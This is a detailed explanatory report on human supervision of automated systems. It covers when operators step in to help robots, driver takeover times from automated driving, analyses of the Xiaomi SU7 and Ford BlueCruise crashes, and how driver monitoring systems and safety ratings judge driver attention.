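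Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot up to the moment they stepped in, and each person could set one waypoint per tunnel. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often at the first sign of a stall, while experienced operators gave the robot time to recover on its own. The robot covered more ground with help from intermediate or experienced operators than alone. Novices' help made no statistically significant difference, and some of their interventions made the robot do worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

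The novices nonetheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators at 6.8, while the intermediate group rated theirs at 4.2. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. A robot that asks therefore suits the people whose answers help the robot least, unless it can also estimate how good an answer will be. The comparison between groups is rough because only five participants were experienced and only 19 of the 27 rated their confidence. Participants could also give only one waypoint, so they could not correct a bad one.

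Even operators with experience can make poor corrections. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely as they corrected a simulated arm on three tasks. The researchers judged the corrections by training a separate controller to a high standard and using its estimate of how quickly each action would lead to success. The person's action was better than the robot's planned action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Overall, 30% of the interventions left the robot further from its goal than when the person took over.

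The same people did better when they demonstrated the task from its beginning than when they corrected the robot. By the researchers' measure, an action in a demonstration led to a route about 1.9 times as long as the best one, compared with about 3.2 times for an action in a correction. Part of the reason may be that a correction begins where the robot has gone wrong, often in an awkward position that the person would never have got into.

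These figures depend on the reference controller, whose estimates may be poor for movements it never tried. A person can also be following a good plan that the controller does not recognise. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the finished controllers often preferred different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. If control returns to the robot only when the person and the controller agree, the robot can wait indefinitely while they prefer different good solutions. This might be why LazyDAgger never gave control back in Tang and Zhi's test.

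People also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than at the first bad movement. This is reasonable because robots often recover, but it means the operator usually intervenes late. If the robot makes a fast, confident mistake, the mistake may be over before the operator can notice a stall.

Poor corrections can still be useful for training if the controller treats them as hints. Q-OIL gives the controller a small reward for trying what the person did, and this reward counts for less as the person intervenes less often. On real robots, its success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of rival methods. During actual operation, the robot has only one attempt, and the deferral rule applies. An operator who improves on the robot's action only slightly more than half of the time is worth calling only when the robot is already doing badly.

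### When help comes too late

Even a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the robot has fallen over. Gao and colleagues point out that the time available for a useful response depends on the physical process, and that slow planning and rapid corrections at the point of contact therefore have to run at the same time.

An operator has the least time to help when a robot is losing its balance. If the robot is modelled as a rigid pole with its weight one metre above the ground and nothing correcting its posture, a lean of one degree grows to about 2.5 degrees after half a second and more than 11 degrees after one second. In Jiang and colleagues' outdoor experiment, the robot took an average of 11 seconds to get going again after an alert from the learned policy. It could wait that long because it had four legs and kept its own balance.

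Tasks that involve contact also leave an operator little time to react. AutoIntervene's monitor checks the controller five times a second and needs two rejections before handing over, so at least 0.2 seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the handover. A gripper moving at 10 cm per second covers 2 cm in that time. If the operator takes another second to react, it moves 10 cm more, which is far too much for a plug already touching its socket. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, describes intervention triggered by uncertainty as immature and finds little formal assurance for long tasks that involve contact.

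A robot that may need help with a delicate insertion must ask for it before touching anything, while it can still hold its position. After contact, a fast automatic controller must limit the force and back off if necessary. The operator can make any decision that can wait ten seconds, such as which socket to use or which way the robot should walk.

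## How long a driver needs to take back control

A robot that can hold its position can wait ten seconds for its operator, but a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in that time. Drivers in experiments take a little under three seconds on average to respond to a takeover request. That average comes almost entirely from simulators and covers only the time until drivers first steer or brake.

### From the signal to stable control

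Suppose a driver is watching a film on a phone when the car issues a request. The driver has to:

1. notice the signal;
2. look up at the road;
3. put down the phone and get hands and feet to the controls;
4. work out what is wrong and which way is clear;
5. steer or brake;
6. bring the car back to a steady course and speed.

The stages overlap, and the third can easily finish before the fourth, so a driver may have both hands on the wheel before knowing which way to turn it.

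Takeover time ends at the fifth stage. Many researchers stop timing when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved through 10% of its travel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that some studies stop earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel or a finger presses a button. Liang and colleagues prefer to stop at the first deliberate steering or braking, because the time drivers take to return their hands and feet to the controls varies little between situations, and the movement may be mostly reflex. The time drivers take to decide what to do depends much more on the traffic and the hazard.

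Even the later measure is a weak indicator of safety, because a startled jerk of the wheel passes the 2-degree threshold just as a well-judged correction does. Several experiments found that drivers with a short time budget or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Some look at how close the car came to hitting something, but a driver can keep a large gap by braking so abruptly that the car behind has no time to react.

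### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary of this research, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies timed people taking over from automation at Level 2 or above, starting with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. They reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

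The researchers analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment that ideally differed in only one way. They also calculated correlations across all the experiments, which covers more conditions, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the younger participants in cheaper simulators. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that combined the two approaches. The table shows average differences from the first analysis.

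| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

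\* Based on five or fewer studies.

In the first row, drivers with a longer time budget are slower to take control. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. People with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they take the wheel. The longest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60. When the situation was urgent, with a collision no more than eight seconds away or an instruction to react as fast as possible, the mean was 2.25 seconds. Because drivers respond faster in urgent situations, a slow takeover can be a sign that they had enough time.

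Motivation may also explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

A driver holding a phone may take longer to move their hands to the wheel than to perceive and understand the signal. The combined model gives a smaller effect than the table for urgent takeovers, but the mean still rises from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds when the driver holds a device. A car at 120 km/h travels 17 metres in half a second, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. Watching a film on a screen fixed to the dashboard delays the driver less.

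### Why the mean is a poor target

Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers near the fast end and a few taking far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If a designer gave every driver only the mean takeover time, a large minority would not have taken control by the time it ran out.

In an illustrative lognormal distribution, takeover time has a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If every driver were holding a phone, the mean would rise by 1.33 seconds to 4.33 seconds. Assuming the standard deviation stays at half the mean, it would rise to about 2.17 seconds.

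| Takeover time | Share exceeding it, mean 3 s | Share exceeding it, mean 4.33 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 71% |
| 5 s | 9% | 29% |
| 7 s | 2% | 11% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 2% |

Using a phone raises the mean takeover time by less than half but makes a takeover of more than seven seconds about five times as likely. With a mean of 3 seconds, the lognormal distribution puts about 2,700 of every million takeovers beyond ten seconds, while a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put one or two there.

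The real tail of takeover times may well be longer, because the slowest participants, those who never responded, had no time to include in the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from extreme cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and say that their analysis cannot establish which time budget is safe.

### The takeover buffer

A driver who starts to brake 6.9 seconds into a seven-second budget has taken over in time by the usual definition and will still hit the obstacle. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

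time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time a driver has left, after taking control, to steer around the hazard, stop or steady the car. Researchers can calculate it after a takeover by subtracting the time the driver took from the time available. Liang and colleagues want designers to choose the buffer in advance and add it to the predicted takeover time.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), included in their review, shows how drivers divide the time they have to take back control of a car travelling at 60 km/h.

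| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Mean buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When the time budget increased from three seconds to seven, drivers took less than a second longer to respond, which left them more than three extra seconds to act. Beyond seven seconds, nearly all of the added time was left for acting. An earlier request therefore usually gives drivers more time to act, even though they take longer to respond to it.

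Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total budget of 8.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. However, the six-second average partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Five of them had compared only two budgets and recommended the longer one, or at least that much time.

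Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within their preset limit. In the illustrative distribution above, a seven-second budget leaves the average driver a four-second buffer, but 41% of takeovers would leave less than four seconds and 9% would leave less than two.

Seven seconds has become the standard time allowed for drivers to take back control in experiments, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, although that study found that drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. On the road, Mercedes-Benz gave drivers ten seconds, according to *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026). UN Regulation 157, the international rule for such systems, also usually requires a car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to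 respond before it may start a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A longer time budget is not always better. A driver who gets a request long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. Drawing on a mixed set of studies, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. Part of that decline is in comfort and efficiency rather than safety. One experiment found ten seconds acceptable, while the older participants in another preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also matters. In a study by Tanshi and Söffker, seven seconds suited cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

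Liang and colleagues conclude that the car should adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation, for example by allowing more time in dense traffic or when cabin sensors show that the driver's hands are full. However, a car can delay a request but cannot issue one before it detects the problem, so it cannot give a slow driver ten seconds' notice of something it first detects four seconds away. To provide an 8.65-second budget at 120 km/h, the car must learn of the problem at least 288 metres ahead, from a sensor, a map or a message from another vehicle.

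### Planned and sudden handovers

Liang's thesis limits adaptive budgets to takeovers the system can foresee, such as the end of an automated stretch of motorway, a construction area or bad weather ahead. She argues that if the car in front brakes suddenly or something enters the lane, the system needs to respond automatically because there is too little time to involve the driver.

A motorway exit is the easiest case, since the route is planned and the car can prepare the driver gradually. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared a single request with a series of three messages: information that a takeover was coming, then a warning, then a command. In a simulator experiment with 32 people, those who got the series were faster to look at the road and take over, were better prepared mentally, trusted the system more and reported a lower workload. The series helped women and people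 who waited for the command before responding the most.

Some of that benefit probably comes from knowing earlier that a handover is coming. In the 129 studies, people who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. A staged warning gives drivers time to finish a message, put down the phone and look at the traffic before they have to steer, whereas in a sudden handover they have to do all of this at once.

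The choice of signal matters more when there is no time to warn the driver in stages. A driver looking at a phone can miss a symbol on the dashboard but will usually hear a chime or feel a vibration. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that people generally responded faster to vibration than to a visual signal, particularly when they were doing a visual task. Combining vibration with other signals could make responses faster still. Vibration at the hands often worked better than vibration in the seat.

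Once a signal reliably gets attention, refining it further saves little time. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal, 2.23 to a sound and 2.18 to a vibration. They took 1.88 seconds when the visual signal and vibration came together, and adding sound did not make them any faster. Zhang and colleagues found that signals indicating where the hazard was did not shorten takeover time, though they may help people choose a better response. They think preparing and training drivers would achieve more than inventing new alarms.

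### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire, killing three young women. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 system, engaged. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

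Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, reproduced for a Chinese newspaper.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA starts |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | NOA warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, with the wheel 22 degrees to the left and the brake pedal at 31% |
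| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |

上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) puts the interval between the warning and the impact at two to four seconds. The driver responded after about one second, much faster than the average in the experiments, and the first inputs were far above the usual thresholds of 2 degrees and 10%. Measured by takeover time alone, this was an excellent result, but it left a buffer of one to three seconds, and the car was still travelling at an estimated 97 km/h when it hit the barrier.

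Full braking might have prevented the crash if the impact came after four seconds, but not if it came after two. Xiaomi had advertised that this version of the car could brake from 100 km/h to a standstill in 35.5 metres, which corresponds to about 48 metres from 116 km/h. The car travelled another 32 metres in the second before the driver took over, so it needed about 80 metres in total. At the speeds Xiaomi reported, it would have covered roughly 60 metres in two seconds or 120 in four. The driver was pressing the brake pedal less than halfway while also steering, perhaps because they were still working out where the road went.

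Xiaomi said that the system detected the obstacle, issued a warning and slowed the car, and that the driver was in control at the moment of impact. According to 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025), the company also said that the car's separate emergency braking function does not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. One automotive researcher told the newspaper that a driver who was within the speed limit and took over promptly should have been able to follow the diversion, but that two seconds might not always be enough. He added that takeover time is a Level 3 concept, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise throughout.

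That correctly describes the driver's role. But a person who has lost track of the road needs the same amount of time to recover at either level. The earlier alerts suggest that this driver's attention had lapsed at least briefly, though they give no information about the final moments.

Liang's list of planned handovers also includes roadworks. They stay in one place, and somebody knows about them in advance. Xiaomi had advertised that NOA could avoid construction zones. On this road, the first warning in the timeline came only when the car was seconds from the barrier, so the handover was sudden even though it was foreseeable.

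The timeline comes from the manufacturer, Xiaomi, which has an obvious interest in how people interpret it. The company said it gave police its system logs and driving data two days after the crash. In August 2026, 虎嗅网's *卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？* (2026) still deferred to the formal investigation on what caused the crash and who was to blame.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found that simulator realism did not significantly predict takeover time. But their most realistic category combined those five studies with 40 that used moving-platform simulators, so the comparison can't show whether real roads are different.

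The largest set of road data in Liang and colleagues' review comes from Favarò and colleagues (2019), who examined 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers testing automated vehicles in California. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the 129 studies.

The people in the Californian vehicles were test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and expect failures. Their times reflect what an alert, practised supervisor can do and are a poor guide to how quickly somebody reading in a Level 3 car would respond. They are therefore not good evidence that simulator studies overstate how long drivers take.

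Simulators can also bias the results in either direction. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry, but they also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen. They may also get several takeovers in an hour, as 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. People were a second faster the second time, so these averages may underestimate how long a commuter would need after a month without a takeover request. The direction of an effect, such as a phone making people slower, is more likely to carry over to the road than its exact size.

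There is even less evidence on tired drivers. The closed-eyes result comes from a few studies, and closing your eyes at an experimenter's request is different from nodding off after a night shift. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because too few papers had recorded them.

Trust is just as hard to reproduce, because a short experiment cannot give people a long-time user's confidence or wariness. 上观新闻 describes a professional tester, Kang Lin, whose car was driving itself at 90 km/h on an elevated road near Shanghai when a damaged "slow" sign came into view. Most of the character was missing, and red lights were flashing around it. Kang guessed that the system might take the sign for a red traffic light, and he already had a foot on the accelerator when the car braked hard. He overrode the braking almost immediately and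 avoided a possible collision from behind. His takeover time, measured from the moment of braking, would have been close to zero because he had completed the first four stages before the car braked.

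## How a car checks that its driver is paying attention

A driver monitoring system measures outward signs of attention, such as the direction of the eyes, and its software has to infer the driver's mental state from them. No sensor in Kang's car could have detected his guess that the car was about to brake.

### What sensors can and cannot measure

The oldest sign of attention that cars check is steering torque, the small twisting force of a hand on the wheel. A relaxed hand on a straight road may produce too little force to register. On a 2016 trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. A touch sensor in the rim can detect a resting hand, but neither method detects where the driver is looking.

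Many newer systems add a camera that faces the driver. Software estimates from the image where the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head misses lizard movements. Tracking the eyelids helps to identify sleep. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), closing the eyes for one or two seconds counts as a microsleep, and three seconds or more counts as sleep.

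Even a good gaze estimate is imprecise. The one in Ford's Mustang Mach-E can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, which is 4.3 metres at a distance of 60 metres, more than the width of a motorway lane. The camera can therefore show whether a driver is facing the windscreen or the central screen, but not whether they are looking at a stopped car or the empty lane beside it.

Inferring whether the driver has understood the scene is even harder. Some drivers in Victor's experiments crashed while looking at the obstacle, and a gaze monitor would probably have classed them as attentive.

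### From the first warning to a lockout

When BlueCruise is on in a 2022 Mach-E, the monitor classifies the driver as distracted after they look away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver still does not look back, the warnings escalate.

| Stage | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shows a warning on the instrument display, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at that display |
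| 8 seconds | Adds the chime if the first warning was only visual |
| Later | Sounds a continuous alarm and adds a warning the driver can feel |
| Still no response | Brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop |

The driver can end the sequence at any point by looking at the road. A look of 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset the five-second timer. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise also checks for steering torque and gives a first visual warning after 15 seconds without it.

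A stricter sequence ends in a lockout. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives bonus points to a system that becomes unavailable for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. A driver can clear a warning just by looking at the road, but the prospect of a lockout gives them a reason to keep watching between warnings. But a driver who keeps using a phone after a lockout no longer has any help with steering.

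### San Antonio: a timer that kept resetting

The driver in the San Antonio crash, aged 44, was heading home to Houston on the evening of 24 February 2024, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had bought the Mach-E new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so the NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the car as a factor. The Honda was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. Its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the Texas limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

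The Ford driver had time to see the Honda. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The car that swerved around the Honda was probably at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so it did not keep the Honda hidden until the last moment.

BlueCruise warned the driver twice in the half-minute before the crash, with 29 seconds and 8 seconds left. Each time, he had been looking away for at least five seconds. The monitor's stored data covers the final five seconds. The distances below assume a steady speed of 74.7 mph.

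| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver looked at the screen for four of the five seconds. But each look at the road reset the timer, so it never came close to five seconds and the car gave no further warning. The monitor classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices, but the danger came from the pattern of repeated looks, which the monitor did not assess.

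The driver probably had his last chance to stop when he first looked at the road in that sequence. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the Ford would have needed about 80 metres to stop, so he had to start braking within 1.2 seconds of looking up. By his next look, he could only have steered around the Honda or hit it more slowly.

People can spot a hazard in four-tenths of a second, but mainly when they expect one. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger people needed about a quarter of a second of video to be right 80% of the time, and older people needed nearly half a second. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people given only a brief look missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped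 car.

The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", which was true by the monitor's definition.

He may also have expected the car to do more than it could. Ford had designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that controls speed, so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for a vehicle its sensors had never registered as moving. The owner's manual did not mention this. Ford told the NTSB that sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target at long range, for example by mistaking a sign or bridge for a stationary vehicle, and that sudden, unnecessary braking affects the traffic behind. Ford considered its approach consistent with the rest of the industry. The car's separate automatic emergency braking was switched on but did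 not respond either.

The investigators attributed the crash mainly to the driver but listed the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

### Philadelphia: facing forward without watching the road

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra at the time, and the Elantra driver was getting out.

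The Ford driver was 23. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash. She had also used cannabis, though the investigators could not tell how recently. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no more than 64 mph, but the car recorded a speed of 72.4 mph.

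Twenty-six seconds before the crash, BlueCruise warned the driver for looking away, and three seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. For the last five seconds, the monitor placed her gaze on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. No timer for looking away was running, so a stricter time limit would have made no difference.

The camera also saved one picture, two seconds before impact. It shows the driver sitting upright with her eyes open, and the edge of an object like a phone is just visible in her hand. In November 2024, investigators had another driver copy her position in a parked Mach-E and look directly at a phone. Each time, the monitor recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The camera tracks the direction of the driver's eyes, but it can miss an object between them and the road.

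The test shows only that she could have used a phone without getting a warning. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone itself. Alcohol could also explain why she did not react, since an impaired driver can look straight at a stopped car without responding. Ford designed the Mach-E's monitor to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication.

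The car's other sensors did little to help. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. They first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The system requested a collision warning only within the last 0.2 seconds.

Speed made this worse. If no other traffic was in the way, the driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly eight seconds at the 45 mph limit, but only about five at 71 mph. BlueCruise allowed that speed because drivers could use it without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the limit. Even with that function on, they could set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

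The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors add up short distractions, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object between the driver and the road, and time their warnings to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. The investigators considered Ford's monitor an improvement on systems that rely on steering torque alone, because it also checked gaze.

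### Adding up short glances

Under Euro NCAP's current criteria, a car earns points for detecting a single look away from the road of three to four seconds, and further points for detecting looks away that add up to ten seconds within any 30. The ten-second count ends only when the driver has watched the road long enough to take in the situation. An earlier version of the rules set this minimum time at two seconds, according to the NTSB.

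| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Detection after 3–4 s |
| Repeated short looks | Not added up | 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that ends the count | 0.2 s | Long enough to take in the situation |
| Phone in the driver's line of sight | Counted as looking at the road in the NTSB's test | Points for detection in several positions |

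It is less certain that a running total would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The two warnings show that the driver looked away twice for at least five seconds each time, for a total of at least ten seconds within a 30-second window. A running total would have reached its limit no later than the second warning, which he got eight seconds before impact, and at most about six seconds before that warning. The bigger difference is that 0.2 seconds of looking at the road would not have cleared the total, so the car could have kept treating him as distracted until the crash.

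But the total would have reset to zero if he had watched the road for two seconds between the warnings or just after the second one, and the car's records do not show whether he did. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This is probably too high for that period, because he had begun looking away at least five seconds before the warning at 29 seconds.

A running total also raises more false alarms, because it includes the glances drivers have to make at mirrors and sideways at junctions. Euro NCAP therefore lets manufacturers treat driving-related glances differently from looks at a screen or a passenger. A car that also adjusts its safety systems to the driver's state may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. Annoyed drivers may switch a monitor off and lose its protection. Under Euro NCAP's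 *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a feature can lose its points if drivers seriously object to it on the road.

One of those adjustments requires no warning about attention. Within a second of the driver looking away, the car sets its collision warning or emergency braking to respond at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual. At 120 km/h, a car travels nearly seven metres in 0.2 seconds.

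Euro NCAP lets a car wait up to 4.5 seconds, instead of the usual three, before warning a driver who is using partial automation. The car must return to the three-second limit in at least one kind of demanding situation, such as complex traffic. Drivers get the extra time because the car is steering, but it also lets them look away for longer when they are likely to rely too much on the automation.

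### Ratings and makers

Driver monitoring now counts for much more in a European car's safety rating. Auto Express reports that alerts for drowsiness and distraction were worth two points before 2026, and that 25 points are now available for a wider set of conditions that adds microsleep, sleep, unresponsive drivers and impairment from alcohol or drugs. To earn them, a system must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and both in bright sun and at night. If dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car must tell the driver.

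Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately, and a car gets little credit for capable automation if it does not keep the driver involved. A system that scores 90 out of 100 for assistance but 60 for driver engagement gets 60 for the two together. A car that relies only on steering torque gets none of the points for checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel. A system also gets ten points if its name includes "assist" and none if it includes "auto" or "pilot".

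The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group in the United States, published its first ratings of safeguards in partially automated vehicles in March 2024. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), a system must meet several requirements to get a "good" rating. It must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, use several kinds of escalating alert, involve the driver in automatic lane changes and switch off its automated features if the driver unfastens the seat belt. None of the 14 systems earned a good rating. CollisionWeek (2024) reports that one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

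| IIHS rating, March 2024 | Systems |
|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise, one of two from Nissan |
| Poor | BMW, Ford (two), Genesis (two), Mercedes-Benz, Tesla (two), Volvo, and the other systems from Lexus and Nissan |

However, at least one system did well in each category. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the institute's president, David Harkey, took this as a sign that makers could fix some of the faults with "nothing more than a simple software update". Some makers were already changing their software, and the Tesla versions tested predated the company's December 2023 recall.

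These ratings depend heavily on what the testers measure. The NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports reached different verdicts on some of the same cars. It also says both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, though IIHS still rated BlueCruise poor overall.

### Whether warnings change what drivers do

Warnings do get drivers to look back at the road, at least briefly, as both BlueCruise drivers did. IIHS has also studied how drivers respond over weeks of everyday travel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) found that people using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. As they learned the warning sequence, they responded sooner and let fewer warnings escalate. But they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each warning, which suggests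 that learning to avoid escalating warnings is only partly the same as learning to supervise the car.

Some drivers go further and deliberately defeat the monitor, so IIHS also tests how well systems resist tampering.

In an IIHS survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more non-driving activities. The survey can't show whether the comfort or the behavior came first, but it suggests that a monitor has to counter whatever the rest of the car has led its owner to believe.

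The NTSB favours designs that keep the driver involved. In some cars, for example, the driver can easily adjust the steering without switching the system off. These systems tend to centre the car in its lane less precisely, and Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged as a result. This works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel, so it doesn't help with hands-free systems such as BlueCruise.

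Tesla's recall of about two million US cars was the largest attempt so far to strengthen driver monitoring in cars already on the road. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak to prevent foreseeable misuse. Tesla did not accept that analysis but agreed to the recall and sent the cars a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. These crashes do not prove that the update failed, since it could have prevented others. To judge its effect, researchers would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and on what kinds of road.

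### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

So far there is little sign that partial automation makes driving much safer overall, a benefit that might make occasional lapses by its supervisors acceptable. PropertyCasualty360 reports that Harkey said in 2024 there was "little evidence it makes driving safer". In *Convenience or Safety System?*, an IIHS study from the same year, Cicchino compared crash rates for BMW and Nissan vehicles and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes.

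A simple comparison of cars with and without these systems can easily mislead. Cars that have them are often newer and usually have emergency braking as well, which itself prevents some crashes. People also use partial automation mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a low crash rate with the system on may be due to the road rather than the system. Reported crash totals are also a poor guide to which maker's system is safest. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the partial-automation crashes in NHTSA's database, but its cars report crashes automatically far more often than other makers' cars do.

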